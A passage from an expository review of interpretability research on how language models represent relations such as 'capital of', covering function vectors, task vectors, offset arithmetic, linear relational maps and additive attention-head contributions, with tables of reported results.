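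Removing attention heads can show whether a model needs them, which adding a vector can't. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, did this in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the outputs of the top function-vector heads with their averages over many tasks, which erases whatever distinguishes one task from another. Accuracy with ten demonstrations fell substantially. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place. The researchers identified the heads on one set of tasks and tested removal on another, so the result isn't just an artefact of selecting heads for the test tasks. The models therefore need these heads to perform well from examples, but whether the heads matter for a worded question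 remains open.

### What the function vector does in a new prompt

The main experiment averaged accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, country-to-capital, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. The vector was inserted into prompts with shuffled demonstrations and into zero-shot prompts, which contained only the query.

| Model and prompt | No vector | Layer average added | Function vector added |
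|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, zero-shot | 5.5% | 9.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled demonstrations | 39.1% | 79.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), zero-shot | 6.7% | not reported | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), zero-shot | 8.2% | not reported | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), shuffled demonstrations | 52.3% | not reported | 96.5% |

*Average accuracy over six tasks, from Todd and colleagues.*

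These percentages leave out queries that the model gets wrong with ten demonstrations. A score of 57.5% therefore means that, with the vector, the model correctly answers 57.5% of the queries it could already answer from examples. Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J experiment without the filter and found very similar results, with slight drops on a few tasks.

The layer average, the same whole-vector average that gave 24.3% on antonyms at layer 12, reached only 9.5% across six tasks at layer 9. This result is hard to compare with those for task vectors, because Todd and colleagues added the vector to the state already at the final token, while Hendel and colleagues replaced that state and reached 72% on capitals with GPT-J. Adding one full state to another may push the network into states it rarely reaches.

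The function vector averaged 57.5%, but its score also varied widely between tasks. In a breakdown from another experiment in the same paper, it scored 83.2% on capitals but only 19.7% on past tenses. On 34 further tasks, it averaged 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in the largest Llama 2. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on a few tasks, including matching athletes to their sports. That is a factual relation much like "capital of", so the capitals result doesn't apply to every kind of fact.

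Todd and colleagues next tried 20 other templates for the receiver prompt, such as "input:" and "output:" in place of "Q:" and "A:". Adding the vector raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. Accuracy varied widely between templates, with a standard deviation of nearly 17 points.

They also tested the vector in ordinary sentences. Given "When you think of Netherlands,", GPT-J continues with tulips, windmills and cheese. With the capitals vector added, it continues "you think of Amsterdam" and then names other Dutch cities. For this test they added the vector at the end of the prompt and at every token the model generated, and counted a success if the capital appeared within ten tokens.

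| Sentence, with a country in place of X | GPT-J | GPT-J with the capitals vector |
|---|---|---|
| A couple of years ago I visited X, and | 3.9% | 56.7% |
| If you ever travel to X, you have to visit | 23.2% | 70.4% |
| When you think of X, | 7.4% | 72.4% |

*How often the capital appeared, from Todd and colleagues.*

These are large effects from a vector that came from lists of question-and-answer pairs. But none of the three sentences calls for a different attribute, so there is again no competing relation. The Netherlands example also can't distinguish "capital of" from "largest city in", because Amsterdam is both.

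Some evidence suggests that the vector is less specific than its name implies. Todd and colleagues measured which words gained most in log probability when they added the capitals vector. For Syria, "Damascus" gained 4.9, but the first fragments of Tartus, Raqqa and Aleppo gained between 3.8 and 4.2. The vector seems to promote Syrian cities in general, with only a modest extra push for the capital. That would usually be enough to produce the right answer, since capitals tend to be mentioned more often than other cities. But a relation code should specify the relation and not just the type of answer, and the vector falls somewhat short of this.

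One test used the antonym vector with a prompt that states a different relation. The sentence "The word X can be understood as a synonym for" calls for a word with the same meaning, but with the vector added, GPT-J gave the opposite in 52.7% of cases, compared with 2.4% without it. This was close to the 55.2% reached in neutral sentences such as "The word X, means". So a function vector can override a relation stated in the prompt, at least for antonyms.

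The results carry over to some newer models but not all. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) repeats the extraction, choosing heads separately for each task. In Qwen3 models the vectors worked, and the effective ones came mainly from the colons immediately before an answer. In Gemma3 models the same method had not yet produced a working zero-shot vector, which could mean that Gemma3 represents tasks differently or that the procedure needs adjusting for it.

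### Adding and subtracting function vectors

If function vectors are a compact code, it might be possible to build the code for one task from the codes for others. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can copy the first item (Italy), give the capital of the first item (Rome), copy the last item (France) or give the capital of the last item (Paris). They extracted function vectors for the first three tasks and combined them to make the fourth:

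Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

Subtracting First-Copy from First-Capital should remove "take the first item" and leave something like "give the capital instead of the country". Adding Last-Copy then supplies "take the last item". They compared the composed vector with a vector extracted directly from Last-Capital demonstrations, and with giving the model the demonstrations themselves. In this comparison they counted every query, including those the model answers incorrectly when given demonstrations.

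| Model | Ten demonstrations | Vector extracted directly | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 86% | 73% | 37% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 81% | 91% | 94% |

*Accuracy on Last-Capital, from Todd and colleagues.*

In GPT-J, the composed vector was surprisingly almost twice as accurate as ten demonstrations, possibly because GPT-J struggles to infer a two-part rule from examples but can carry it out once both parts are specified. In the middle-sized model, though, the composed vector was half as accurate as the direct vector, so model size doesn't explain the pattern.

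Other tasks gave mixed results. For translating the last item into French, the composed vector reached only 6% in GPT-J and 17% in the largest Llama 2, while demonstrations reached 45% and 84%. Composition isn't necessarily to blame in Llama 2, because the directly extracted vector reached only 13%. Function vectors seem to capture this task badly whether they are composed or extracted directly. Composition fails more clearly when the direct vector works and the composed one doesn't, as with capitals in the 13-billion-parameter model.

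Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when one part of the task selects a word from the prompt and another transforms it, since the two parts may rely on separate mechanisms. The successful compositions are good evidence that "capital of" can be separated from "the last item" in some models. The basic experiments don't test this separation because their prompts contain only one possible subject.

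The sums also closely resemble the word-vector arithmetic behind the offset view. Todd and colleagues reject that comparison, partly because no fixed offset could turn "big" into "small" and also "small" into "big", as an antonym vector must.

### How training produces a task vector

A model could learn from examples without a compact task vector, by comparing the query with each demonstration separately or by spreading the task over many layers and positions. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines when a vector forms by training small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. In one task, each prompt contains pairs of an input x and an output w·x, where w is a hidden set of weights that changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to infer w from the pairs, so w corresponds to the relation.

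They then followed the 2023 procedure, moving a vector from a prompt with examples into a prompt without any. In a three-layer model, this reduced the squared error to about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. A task vector had therefore formed without any training designed to encourage it, though it gave less accurate predictions than the examples did.

In Yang and colleagues' small models, the task vector formed when each output directly followed its input, but not when a separate token stood between them, such as the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. Yang and colleagues suspect that large pretrained models use the arrow's meaning as a cue to summarize the task, whereas for their small models it was an empty position. On the w·x task, the vector was clearest in models of moderate depth, and in deeper ones the information spread over several layers. The vector was also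 clearest after a few examples, around the fourth in several models, and became more diffuse as the prompt grew longer.

To force a compact vector, they added a second term to the training objective:

loss = error on prompts with examples + error on prompts without examples, after a transplant

In eight-layer models with ordinary training, the transplant did almost no better than guessing. With the extra training term, it came close to the models' normal performance, as long as the vector was in a middle or late layer. Performance on prompts with examples was about the same under both kinds of training. So two models can be equally good at learning from examples when only one of them has a vector that works when transplanted. Good performance from examples therefore wouldn't have been enough to predict that transplants would succeed in GPT-J and Llama.

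In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) studied when task vectors form during training. They trained a small transformer that had to tell apart four families of regression problems. Early on, its middle-layer vectors for three of the families overlapped, and it used one general method for all three. As the vectors separated, the model began to use a more efficient method for each family, so the task representation and the ability to use it emerged together. In OLMo-7B, a language model with publicly released training checkpoints, the two also developed together, but more gradually.

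They also asked why task vectors work better for some tasks than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors for "find the first noun" and for the logical operation AND each formed a distinct cluster, while vectors for XOR overlapped with those for prompts that had no consistent rule. Transplanting the average vector improved accuracy by up to about 14% on the well-separated tasks and by only about 2% on the others.

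A vector that clearly encodes the task doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Han and colleagues measured how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same task. On the word-finding tasks, a more informative prompt raised this share from 0.68 to 0.97, but raised accuracy only from 25.5% to 34.4%. Further training of the first ten layers gave a similar share, 0.95, but an accuracy of 69.4%. The model may have identified the task in both cases but still performed it poorly when given only the more informative prompt.

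Yin and Steinhardt tracked individual heads during the training of the Pythia models. Many heads that became function-vector heads began as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. They speculate that simple copying helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism. That would explain why the two kinds of head behave alike in some ways even though, in most of their models, the top 2% of each kind don't overlap.

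### From demonstrations to worded questions

In both 2023 methods, the model has to infer a relation such as "capital of" from demonstration pairs like Japan and Tokyo. The prompt "The capital of France is" states the relation outright, and neither method shows that the final token holds the same vector in both cases.

Todd and colleagues suggest that models represent a relation similarly whether it comes from demonstrations or a worded question, because function vectors work in ordinary sentences. But this shows only that the later layers can respond to the vector there. Showing that a worded question produces the same vector would require starting from such a question. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the selected heads draw mainly on the outputs in the demonstrations, and a worded question has none. Either these heads attend to something else, such as the word "capital",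 or other heads bring in the relation.

A model can also represent the same task in more than one way. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies a second set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that also produce task representations. These heads are largely different from the 20 strongest function-vector heads. If one model can represent a task in two ways from the same kind of prompt, we can't assume that demonstrations and worded questions produce the same representation.

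One experiment would remove the function-vector heads while the model completes "The capital of France is" and check whether it still outputs "Paris". Another would take a vector from the final token of a worded question and test whether it works like a function vector in a bare prompt such as "France →". If removing the heads had little effect and the transplanted vector still worked, the worded question would have a representation of the relation that transfers between prompts but comes from different heads.

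## The view that applying a relation means adding an offset

Several years before the first transformers, simple arithmetic on word vectors could already answer questions about capitals. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained small networks on news text to predict words from their neighbours. The training gave every word a single vector, which stays the same in every sentence. Subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" gives an offset, and adding this offset to "Italy" gives a vector close to "Rome":

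vector(Paris) − vector(France) + vector(Italy) ≈ vector(Rome)

On the offset view, a language model completes "The capital of France is" by first representing France in the final token's vector, then adding an offset that turns that vector into a representation of Paris. The same offset should turn a representation of Italy into one of Rome, and a representation of Japan into one of Tokyo.

In the 2013 work, the method answered with the word whose vector was closest to the sum, excluding the three words in the question. This exclusion helps the method because it hides cases where the sum is still closest to "Italy". Mikolov and colleagues tested about 19,500 questions covering 14 types of relation, and their best network answered 65.6% exactly right. Averaging the offset over ten example pairs instead of one raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, presumably because the offset from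 a single pair also contains details of that pair.

### From Poland to Warsaw

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for this arithmetic in transformers with between 124 million and 176 billion parameters. Each prompt contained one worked example, such as a question about the capital of France with the answer "Paris", followed by a new question, such as one about the capital of Poland. They applied the logit lens to the final token after every layer. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, the top word for the Poland question was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards.

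They compare this to a program that calls a function, get_capital(x). The model first forms the argument, Poland, and then applies the function to it. The top word then stops changing, a stage they call saturation. They saw the same sequence in most of their models on three tasks: naming capitals, capitalizing a colour word ("brown" to "Brown") and putting verbs into the past tense. The switch came about two thirds of the way through the network, and the pattern was clearer in larger models. Their averages include only prompts that the model answered correctly.

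In staged retrieval, attention heads extract the attribute from the subject's position, whereas here they move the subject itself to the final token, where an MLP layer converts it into the attribute. One model could use both routes, since Geva and colleagues found that MLP layers also promoted the answer to the top in some prompts. Merullo and colleagues speculate that when a model can't enrich the subject in advance, it copies the bare subject and converts it later.

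The subject doesn't always show up first, either. In the logit-lens readings by Lu and colleagues, the relation word often did.

### Moving the offset to another prompt

The logit lens shows that "Warsaw" replaced "Poland", but not whether the model did this by adding a general-purpose vector. To test that, Merullo and colleagues recorded the output of the MLP layer that made the switch in a single prompt. They then replaced the outputs of MLP layers 18 to 23 with this vector in prompts unrelated to capitals, such as the words "table mug free China" repeated several times and cut off just before the next "China". The model normally continues the pattern with "China", but it should produce "Beijing" if the vector encodes "capital of".

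| Task | Correct word ranked first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capitalizing a word | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Verb to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

*Effect of the substituted vector in GPT-2 Medium, from Merullo and colleagues.*

These success rates are low for a vector that is supposed to apply the relation. In the most common failure, the model's top prediction was still the country itself. Sometimes the model produced an unrelated city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Medium had never learned the capitals of some rarely mentioned countries, which would explain part of the 37%.

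The vector consistently raised the rank of the right answers. On average, the correct capital moved from roughly tenth place to third, and the correct US state capital moved from 17th to fourth. These averages use reciprocal ranks, which give extra weight to prompts where the answer ranked high.

The starting rank of ten is informative. Leaving aside normalization, the score for "Beijing" after the intervention is

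score(Beijing) = u · (x + o) = u · x + u · o

where u is the output layer's vector for "Beijing", x is the final token's vector and o is the offset. The second term is the same whether x represents China or Brazil. The offset can therefore favour capitals in general, but the preference for Beijing over other capitals has to come from x. In the nonsense prompts, x represented China and seems to have favoured Beijing somewhat already, although nothing in the prompt mentioned capitals. Attention heads could still have added more about China in the last layers, but the MLP layers could not, because the same fixed vector had replaced all of their outputs. On this reading, the offset view is close to the additive view.

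Replacing the output of any single layer gave a smaller boost, about the same size for each layer. Merullo and colleagues take this to mean that the model makes several similar updates in a row. On GPT-J, the same procedure worked well for capitalizing words but had only weak effects on the capital cities and past tense tasks. They say they may have chosen the wrong layers for GPT-J, or that the model may solve these tasks in a less general way.

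The capitals vector also helped when the prompt was a real question without a worked example. Asked for the capital of Poland, GPT-2 Medium tends to begin a full sentence instead of answering "Warsaw" immediately. With the vector in layers 19 to 23, the share of immediate correct answers rose from 5.6% to 33.0%. Some of this gain may come from the vector changing the answer's format, since the question already stated the relation.

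### Removing the MLP layers

If late MLP layers supply the offset, a model without them should still be able to copy an answer from the prompt, but not produce one that isn't there. Merullo and colleagues tested this with two nearly identical sets of prompts about coloured objects. In one, the worked example's answer was "silver", so the model could copy "brown" from the text. In the other, it was "Silver", so the model had to produce "Brown", which wasn't in the text.

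They removed MLP layers from the top of the network downwards. Removing 24 of them lowered BLOOM's accuracy by 73 points, to 1%, when it had to capitalize the word, but by only 17 points when it could copy the word. The other models showed the same gap, and so did a version of the test on capital cities in which the prompt already stated the answer. In that version, GPT-2 Medium's top word became "Warsaw" at layer 16 without having been "Poland" at any earlier layer.

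The test removes everything those layers do, so it doesn't show that they add an offset. In a more specific follow-up in GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues removed the MLP layers in the top third of the network, which reduced accuracy on the capitalizing version from 41% to 4.5%. Adding one fixed capitalizing vector in their place raised accuracy to 29.5%, recovering most of the loss, and subtracting it instead reduced accuracy to zero. However, capitalizing a word requires no knowledge of the world, and the transplants were less successful for capital cities.

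### How the subject gets to the final token

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied the same process in prompts without worked examples, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". They tested 15 phrasings and 15 countries, mainly on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers.

In that model, "France" becomes prominent at the final token in layer 9 and "Paris" overtakes it in layer 10. Lv and colleagues traced the first step to two attention heads, one in each of these layers, that attend mostly to the country and copy its name to the final token. The layer-9 head also helps turn the country into its capital. When the researchers applied its copying matrix to a country's vector, capitals appeared among the top five words, even if they took that vector from before the first layer. So the offset isn't the only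 thing that turns France into Paris. This head resembles the ones Geva and colleagues found, which map subjects directly to attributes.

For the second step, they approximated each MLP layer's output with a regression:

MLP output ≈ b + w₁ × (head 1's output) + … + w₁₂ × (head 12's output) + w × (incoming residual stream)

Each w is a single number, and b is one vector shared by all the prompts. Only b doesn't depend on the country, so it is the regression's estimate of the offset. Replacing the real MLP outputs with these approximations barely changed the right answer's average score (13.08 and 13.15 in the two versions).

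Decoding the output of layer 10's MLP gives almost no probability to either the country or the capital, so Lv and colleagues looked only at the part of the vector in the plane containing the output layer's vectors for the two words. Within that plane, the direction of b was close to the direction from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, compared with 0.361 for the full MLP output. The similarity for b was 0.82 in GPT-2 Large, 0.66 in GPT-2 Medium, and 0.88 and 0.77 in two layers of Llama-2-7B. For products and their developers, it was 0.64 in GPT-2 Small.

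These similarities are weaker evidence than they would be in the full space, which has hundreds of dimensions, because a random direction in a plane would reach a similarity of at least 0.946 about one time in ten. The similarities also don't show how much of b lies in the plane. Adding b to a prompt about a different relation would test the offset more directly.

The pattern also failed in one model. For the capital of England, an MLP layer in OPT-1.3B pointed from "England" towards "not" (0.78) and hardly at all towards "London" (0.1). "Not" is a safe continuation of "the capital of England is". Lv and colleagues conclude that researchers have to examine MLP layers case by case.

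Merullo and colleagues tracked the answer's rank, which stays at the top once it gets there, so the last layers looked inactive. Lv and colleagues correct this account by showing that the answer's probability falls sharply in the last two layers of GPT-2 Small. They attribute the drop to a general mechanism that shifts probability towards common words.

They also reversed the word order, using prompts such as "France's capital is". The same main heads were active, and b pointed in nearly the same direction as before (0.944). Because "France" comes before "capital" in this order, the relation can't come from the vector at "France".

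Neither paper explains how "capital of" reaches the final token. If an MLP layer there adds the offset for capitals and not the one for currencies, something in the final token's vector must already specify the relation. Lv and colleagues looked for what activates the copying heads and found only scattered components with small individual effects. One candidate was a head in layer 7 that attends to "capital" in the reversed prompts. The offset is therefore better understood as the effect of an earlier code for the relation than as the code itself.

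### When several subjects share an answer

Capitals suit an offset because each country has its own. Official languages don't, because Argentina and Mexico share one. If a single offset took both countries exactly to "Spanish", then

Argentina + o = Spanish and Mexico + o = Spanish, so Argentina = Mexico

If adding the same offset to Argentina and Mexico had to give exactly the vector for "Spanish", the two countries would need identical vectors. In practice the sum only has to be closer to "Spanish" than to any other word, but an offset preserves every difference between the two countries' vectors, including those irrelevant to the relation.

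Merullo and colleagues tested six further relations in GPT-2 Medium to see whether this matters. Each prompt again contained one worked example.

| Relation | Example | Type | Accuracy | Subject becomes prominent before the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal to its kind | anaconda → snake | many-to-many | 30.4% | no |
| Person to nationality | Balzac → French | many-to-one | 73.2% | no |
| Country to language | Argentina → Spanish | many-to-many | 71.2% | no |
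| Adjective to its "un-" form | able → unable | one-to-one | 12.0% | yes |
| Verb to third person | become → becomes | one-to-one | 22.4% | yes |
| Noun to plural | album → albums | one-to-one | 51.6% | only some of the time |

*From Merullo and colleagues.*

They conclude that the model uses the mechanism only for one-to-one relations. Plurals are an exception, since they are one-to-one but mostly don't show the pattern. The evidence is also indirect, because it comes from logit-lens traces rather than transplants, and the logit lens can miss a subject that is present.

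But GPT-2 Medium was much more accurate on nationalities and languages, where the pattern was absent, than on the "un-" adjectives, where it was present. So the model must have some other way to answer many factual questions. For example, the offset view, as Merullo and colleagues state it, doesn't cover converting France into "French" for "The official language of France is".

### Replacing the offset with a linear map

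A linear map can ignore differences that an offset has to keep. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, proposed that for many relations the model's computation is close to

attribute = W × subject + b

where W is a matrix and b is a vector, both specific to the relation. An offset is the special case in which W is the identity matrix, which leaves the subject's vector unchanged. For languages, W could shrink the difference between Argentina and Mexico to nearly nothing, so that both countries end up at "Spanish".

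The subject here is the vector at the subject's last token after an early or middle layer. The attribute is the vector at the final token after the last layer. Hernandez and colleagues estimated W and b from the model itself, without training anything:

1. Run a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and record the subject's vector s₀ and the resulting final vector F(s₀).
2. Compute how much each number in F(s₀) would change if each number in s₀ changed slightly. This table of rates is W, known as the Jacobian.
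3. Set b = F(s₀) − W × s₀, so that the map is exactly right for this subject.
4. Repeat for eight subjects, using the other seven as worked examples in each prompt, and average the results.

The estimated W underestimated how much the output changes between subjects. For capitals, the real change was about four times as large as W predicted, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J).

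They then measured faithfulness, which is how often the map and the full model have the same top word for new subjects. They tested 47 relations in GPT-J, and faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of them. It varied a great deal:

| Relation | Distinct answers in the dataset | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 92% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% |
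| Country to language | 14 | 88% |
| Adjective to antonym | 95 | 69% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% |

*From Hernandez and colleagues.*

The map does well on languages, which have shared answers, and fairly well on antonyms, which no single offset can handle. The country sample is small, though, since the capitals dataset contained 24 countries and each trial used eight of them to estimate the map.

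GPT-J named the chief executives of 69 companies correctly, so the failures aren't due to a lack of knowledge. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that people and companies form too large a set of answers for the model to encode linearly in one layer. In a related result, Popovič and Färber found that a relation's range of possible answers predicted how precisely their probes at the final token could recognize the relation.

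Hernandez and colleagues also tested an offset, computed as the average of attribute minus subject over the same eight examples. It was less faithful than the full map in all four categories of relation they studied. This is evidence against a pure offset between the subject's position and the output, but it doesn't quite test the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium. For capitals, Hernandez and colleagues took the subject vector from layer 3 at the subject's position, whereas Merullo and colleagues' offset acts at the final token, after two thirds of the layers have processed the prompt.

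Offsets can also work better in part of the vector than in the whole. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, transformed the internal vectors of Llama-2-7B using the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings. The nearest neighbour of sums such as Athens − Greece + China was then the right word 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. In effect, this method applies a matrix and then adds the offset. The result shows that the geometry exists, but not that the model uses it to answer questions.

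### What the linear map reveals about the relation

To check whether the model uses the information that W reads, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. They computed the change to the subject's vector that should turn one answer into another:

change to subject = W⁻¹ × (new attribute − old attribute)

In practice, the edit used an approximate inverse of W, because noise in W's weakest directions would otherwise dominate the result. Adding the change made GPT-J produce the new answer in 99% of cases for capitals, and in 81% on average across relations. W therefore identifies parts of the subject's vector that control the answer. But the edit makes France resemble another country while the relation stays the same, so it isn't evidence about how the model represents "capital of".

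Two tests of the map also show how much the subject's vector contains regardless of the question, and the results fit staged retrieval. The map was estimated from prompts that state the relation, but it worked about as well on subject vectors from prompts containing only the subject. In the other test, the prompt falsely stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, and GPT-J almost always repeated "Oslo" when it had to complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts covering many relations, the map applied to the last mention of the subject ranked the true answer first 54% of the time, while the model did so 2% of the time.

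For a prompt with a fixed relation, W and b summarize everything that happens between the subject's vector and the output, including the effects of the attention heads that read the subject's position and of the vector that guides them at the final token. The map could therefore be faithful whether the model works by staged retrieval, by offsets at the final token, or by both.

The linear map for a relation may not be specific to that relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract broad properties that several relations share. For example, the map from a capital city to its country and the map from a dish to its country both extract a general "country of" property. The maps generalized only to new relations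 with similar meanings.

The same may be true of the map for "capital of". Hernandez and colleagues' maps for capitals and largest cities score 88% and 92%, but in many countries the capital is also the largest city. Comparing the two maps on countries where the answers differ would show whether they encode two relations or a single preference for a country's best-known city.

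## The view that relation and subject contributions simply add up

Given the prompt "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, ranks "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. Belgium is a country with no connection to the tower, while Paris is closely connected to the tower but isn't a country. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda argue that the model ranks such answers highly because some of its components raise the scores of things connected with the Eiffel Tower and others raise the scores of countries. "France" ranks first because it gains from both, so no single component has to identify the right answer.

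### Two sets with the answer in common

For each prompt, Chughtai and colleagues define a set S of attributes that belong to the subject under any relation, and a set R of attributes that the relation gives for any subject. For France and "capital of", S would include French, the euro and Paris, and R would include London, Rome and Paris. The correct attribute is in both.

They call a computation additive if it meets three conditions. First, several components each raise the correct answer's score directly and independently. Second, those components differ in which other words they favour. Third, their contributions reinforce one another on the correct answer, even if some components would rank another word first. The second condition excludes the trivial case in which two identical heads double the model's confidence.

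Their toy example is a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the multiples of 6. Or it could add one point if the number is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, then check whether the total exceeds 1.5, which requires both points.

The invented scores below show how the same thing could happen with a capital. Zero means that a contribution neither favours nor disfavours a word relative to the average word.

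| Word | Contribution from the subject, France | Contribution from the relation, "capital of" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| French | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| London | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rome | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| euro | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

*Invented numbers, not measurements from a model.*

The subject's contribution alone would make the model answer "French", and the relation's alone would make it answer "London". Together they put "Paris" two points ahead. The gap widens when the model converts scores into probabilities, because the conversion is exponential. If these five words were the whole vocabulary, "Paris" would have a probability of 34% from the subject alone, 24% from the relation alone and 80% from both. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this is why models can raise the scores of wrong answers too and still answer correctly. If the prompt asked about Japan instead,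 only the subject column would change.

### Attributing a score to heads and words

To look for such contributions in real models, Chughtai and colleagues used direct logit attribution, which multiplies one component's output at the final token by the output layer's vector for a word. The result is the number of points the component adds directly to the word's score, ignoring any effect through later components.

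They also extended the method to split a head's contribution by the tokens it copies from. This is possible because a head's output is already a weighted sum over tokens:

head's points for "France" = sum over tokens of [attention weight on the token × (vector copied from the token · u)]

where u is the output layer's vector for "France". They could then compare the points that came from the subject's tokens with those that came from the relation's tokens, averaged over all prompts with the same relation. If the subject's tokens supplied more than ten times as many points for the correct attribute, they called the component a subject head. If the relation's tokens supplied more than ten times as many, they called it a relation head, and they called everything in between a mixed head. They acknowledge that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

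The label depends on where a head reads, which doesn't always match the information it carries. In all of the prompts, the subject comes before the relation, so the vectors at the relation's tokens may already contain information about the subject. The label also applies to one relation at a time, so a relation head for sports may be a mixed head for countries.

The dataset was small, with 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, including a country's capital, a landmark's country, an athlete's sport and a food's main nutrient. Chughtai and colleagues kept only facts for which Pythia-2.8b ranked the correct attribute among its top ten words, usually first. They ran shorter checks on sports and countries in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the larger Pythia-6.9b, and found all three types of head in these models too. Other researchers have since adopted similar categories. For example, *How Do LLMs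 Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tracks mover, relation and mixture heads in GPT-2 models as they learn facts about invented people.

### What the heads and MLP layers add

In Pythia-2.8b, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct attribute's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the score. No single mechanism dominates, and the mix varies between relations. Seven of the ten heads that contributed most for "plays the sport of" were mixed, compared with four of the ten for "is in the country of".

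Subject heads promote attributes of the subject, often regardless of which relation is requested. One head in layer 22 promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan, and a subject head still promotes it when the prompt is about his country of origin. Chughtai and colleagues say that such heads "misfire". Some promote several kinds of attribute, such as a layer-17 head that promotes a place's country, currency and cities. These heads resemble the GPT-2 head that Geva and colleagues found, which maps "Japanese" to "Tokyo" but "Israel" to "Hebrew".

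Relation heads promote a class of answers without favouring the right one. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the top words from the most important relation head included "games", "roles", "soccer" and "tennis", but also "ballet" and "violin", and "basketball" was only 31st. The second most important head promoted chess, opera and guitar. Both heads seem to promote things one can play, a much wider category than sports. For "England has the capital city of", the leading head's top words were "city" and "cities". London was eighth, and the top 50 also included New York and Chicago, which aren't capitals of countries.

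The breadth of these heads does little harm for Michael Jordan, because nothing about him promotes "violin". It matters more when one subject has two answers of the same type, as Australia does with Canberra and Sydney. A model would need a more specific contribution to favour the capital over the largest city, so these heads supply at most part of a relation code. The dataset doesn't test this case, because it has no relation for largest city.

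The MLP layers at the final token also promote a class of answers. For England's capital, their combined output most strongly promoted Budapest, Oslo, Birmingham and Belfast, and London wasn't in the top 50. The answers they promoted hardly changed with the subject. This differs from the account by Lv and colleagues, in which a late MLP layer moves the final token's vector from "France" towards "Paris". *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studies questions with several correct answers, also reports that MLP layers use information about the subject to promote answers. Chughtai and colleagues examined only part of what MLP layers do, and note that for some relations the layers' indirect effects do depend on the subject.

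### Cutting the direct path

To check that each mechanism matters, Chughtai and colleagues cut the direct path from one type of component to the output and measured the change in loss, or prediction error. They didn't remove the components entirely because other parts of a model can compensate for that.

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
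| has the capital city of | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| is in the country of | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays the sport of | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

*Change in loss when the component's direct path to the output is cut, from Chughtai and colleagues.*

Losing the relation heads hurts so much, even though they don't favour the right answer, because the correct country competes with the whole vocabulary as well as with other countries. Without the relation heads, all the countries become less likely relative to other words. The percentages also depend on the starting loss, which was much lower for countries (0.51) than for capitals (1.41), so they aren't directly comparable between rows.

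Direct attribution can also misstate a head's net effect, because later components may amplify or cancel what the head adds. Lv and colleagues fitted a regression to the output of the layer 9 MLP in GPT-2 Small. The head that copies the country's name had a weight of +0.08, and another head had a weight of −0.64, so the MLP cancelled nearly two thirds of that second head's output. Direct attribution would count the second head's full contribution and include the cancellation under the MLP layers.

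### Swapping relation heads between subjects

If relation heads ignore the subject, their outputs should be interchangeable between prompts that ask the same question about different subjects. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by transplanting the outputs of the top five relation heads from one such prompt into another, for example from a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport into one about Tom Brady's. If those outputs carried information about Jordan, the transplant should make "basketball" more likely and "football" less likely.

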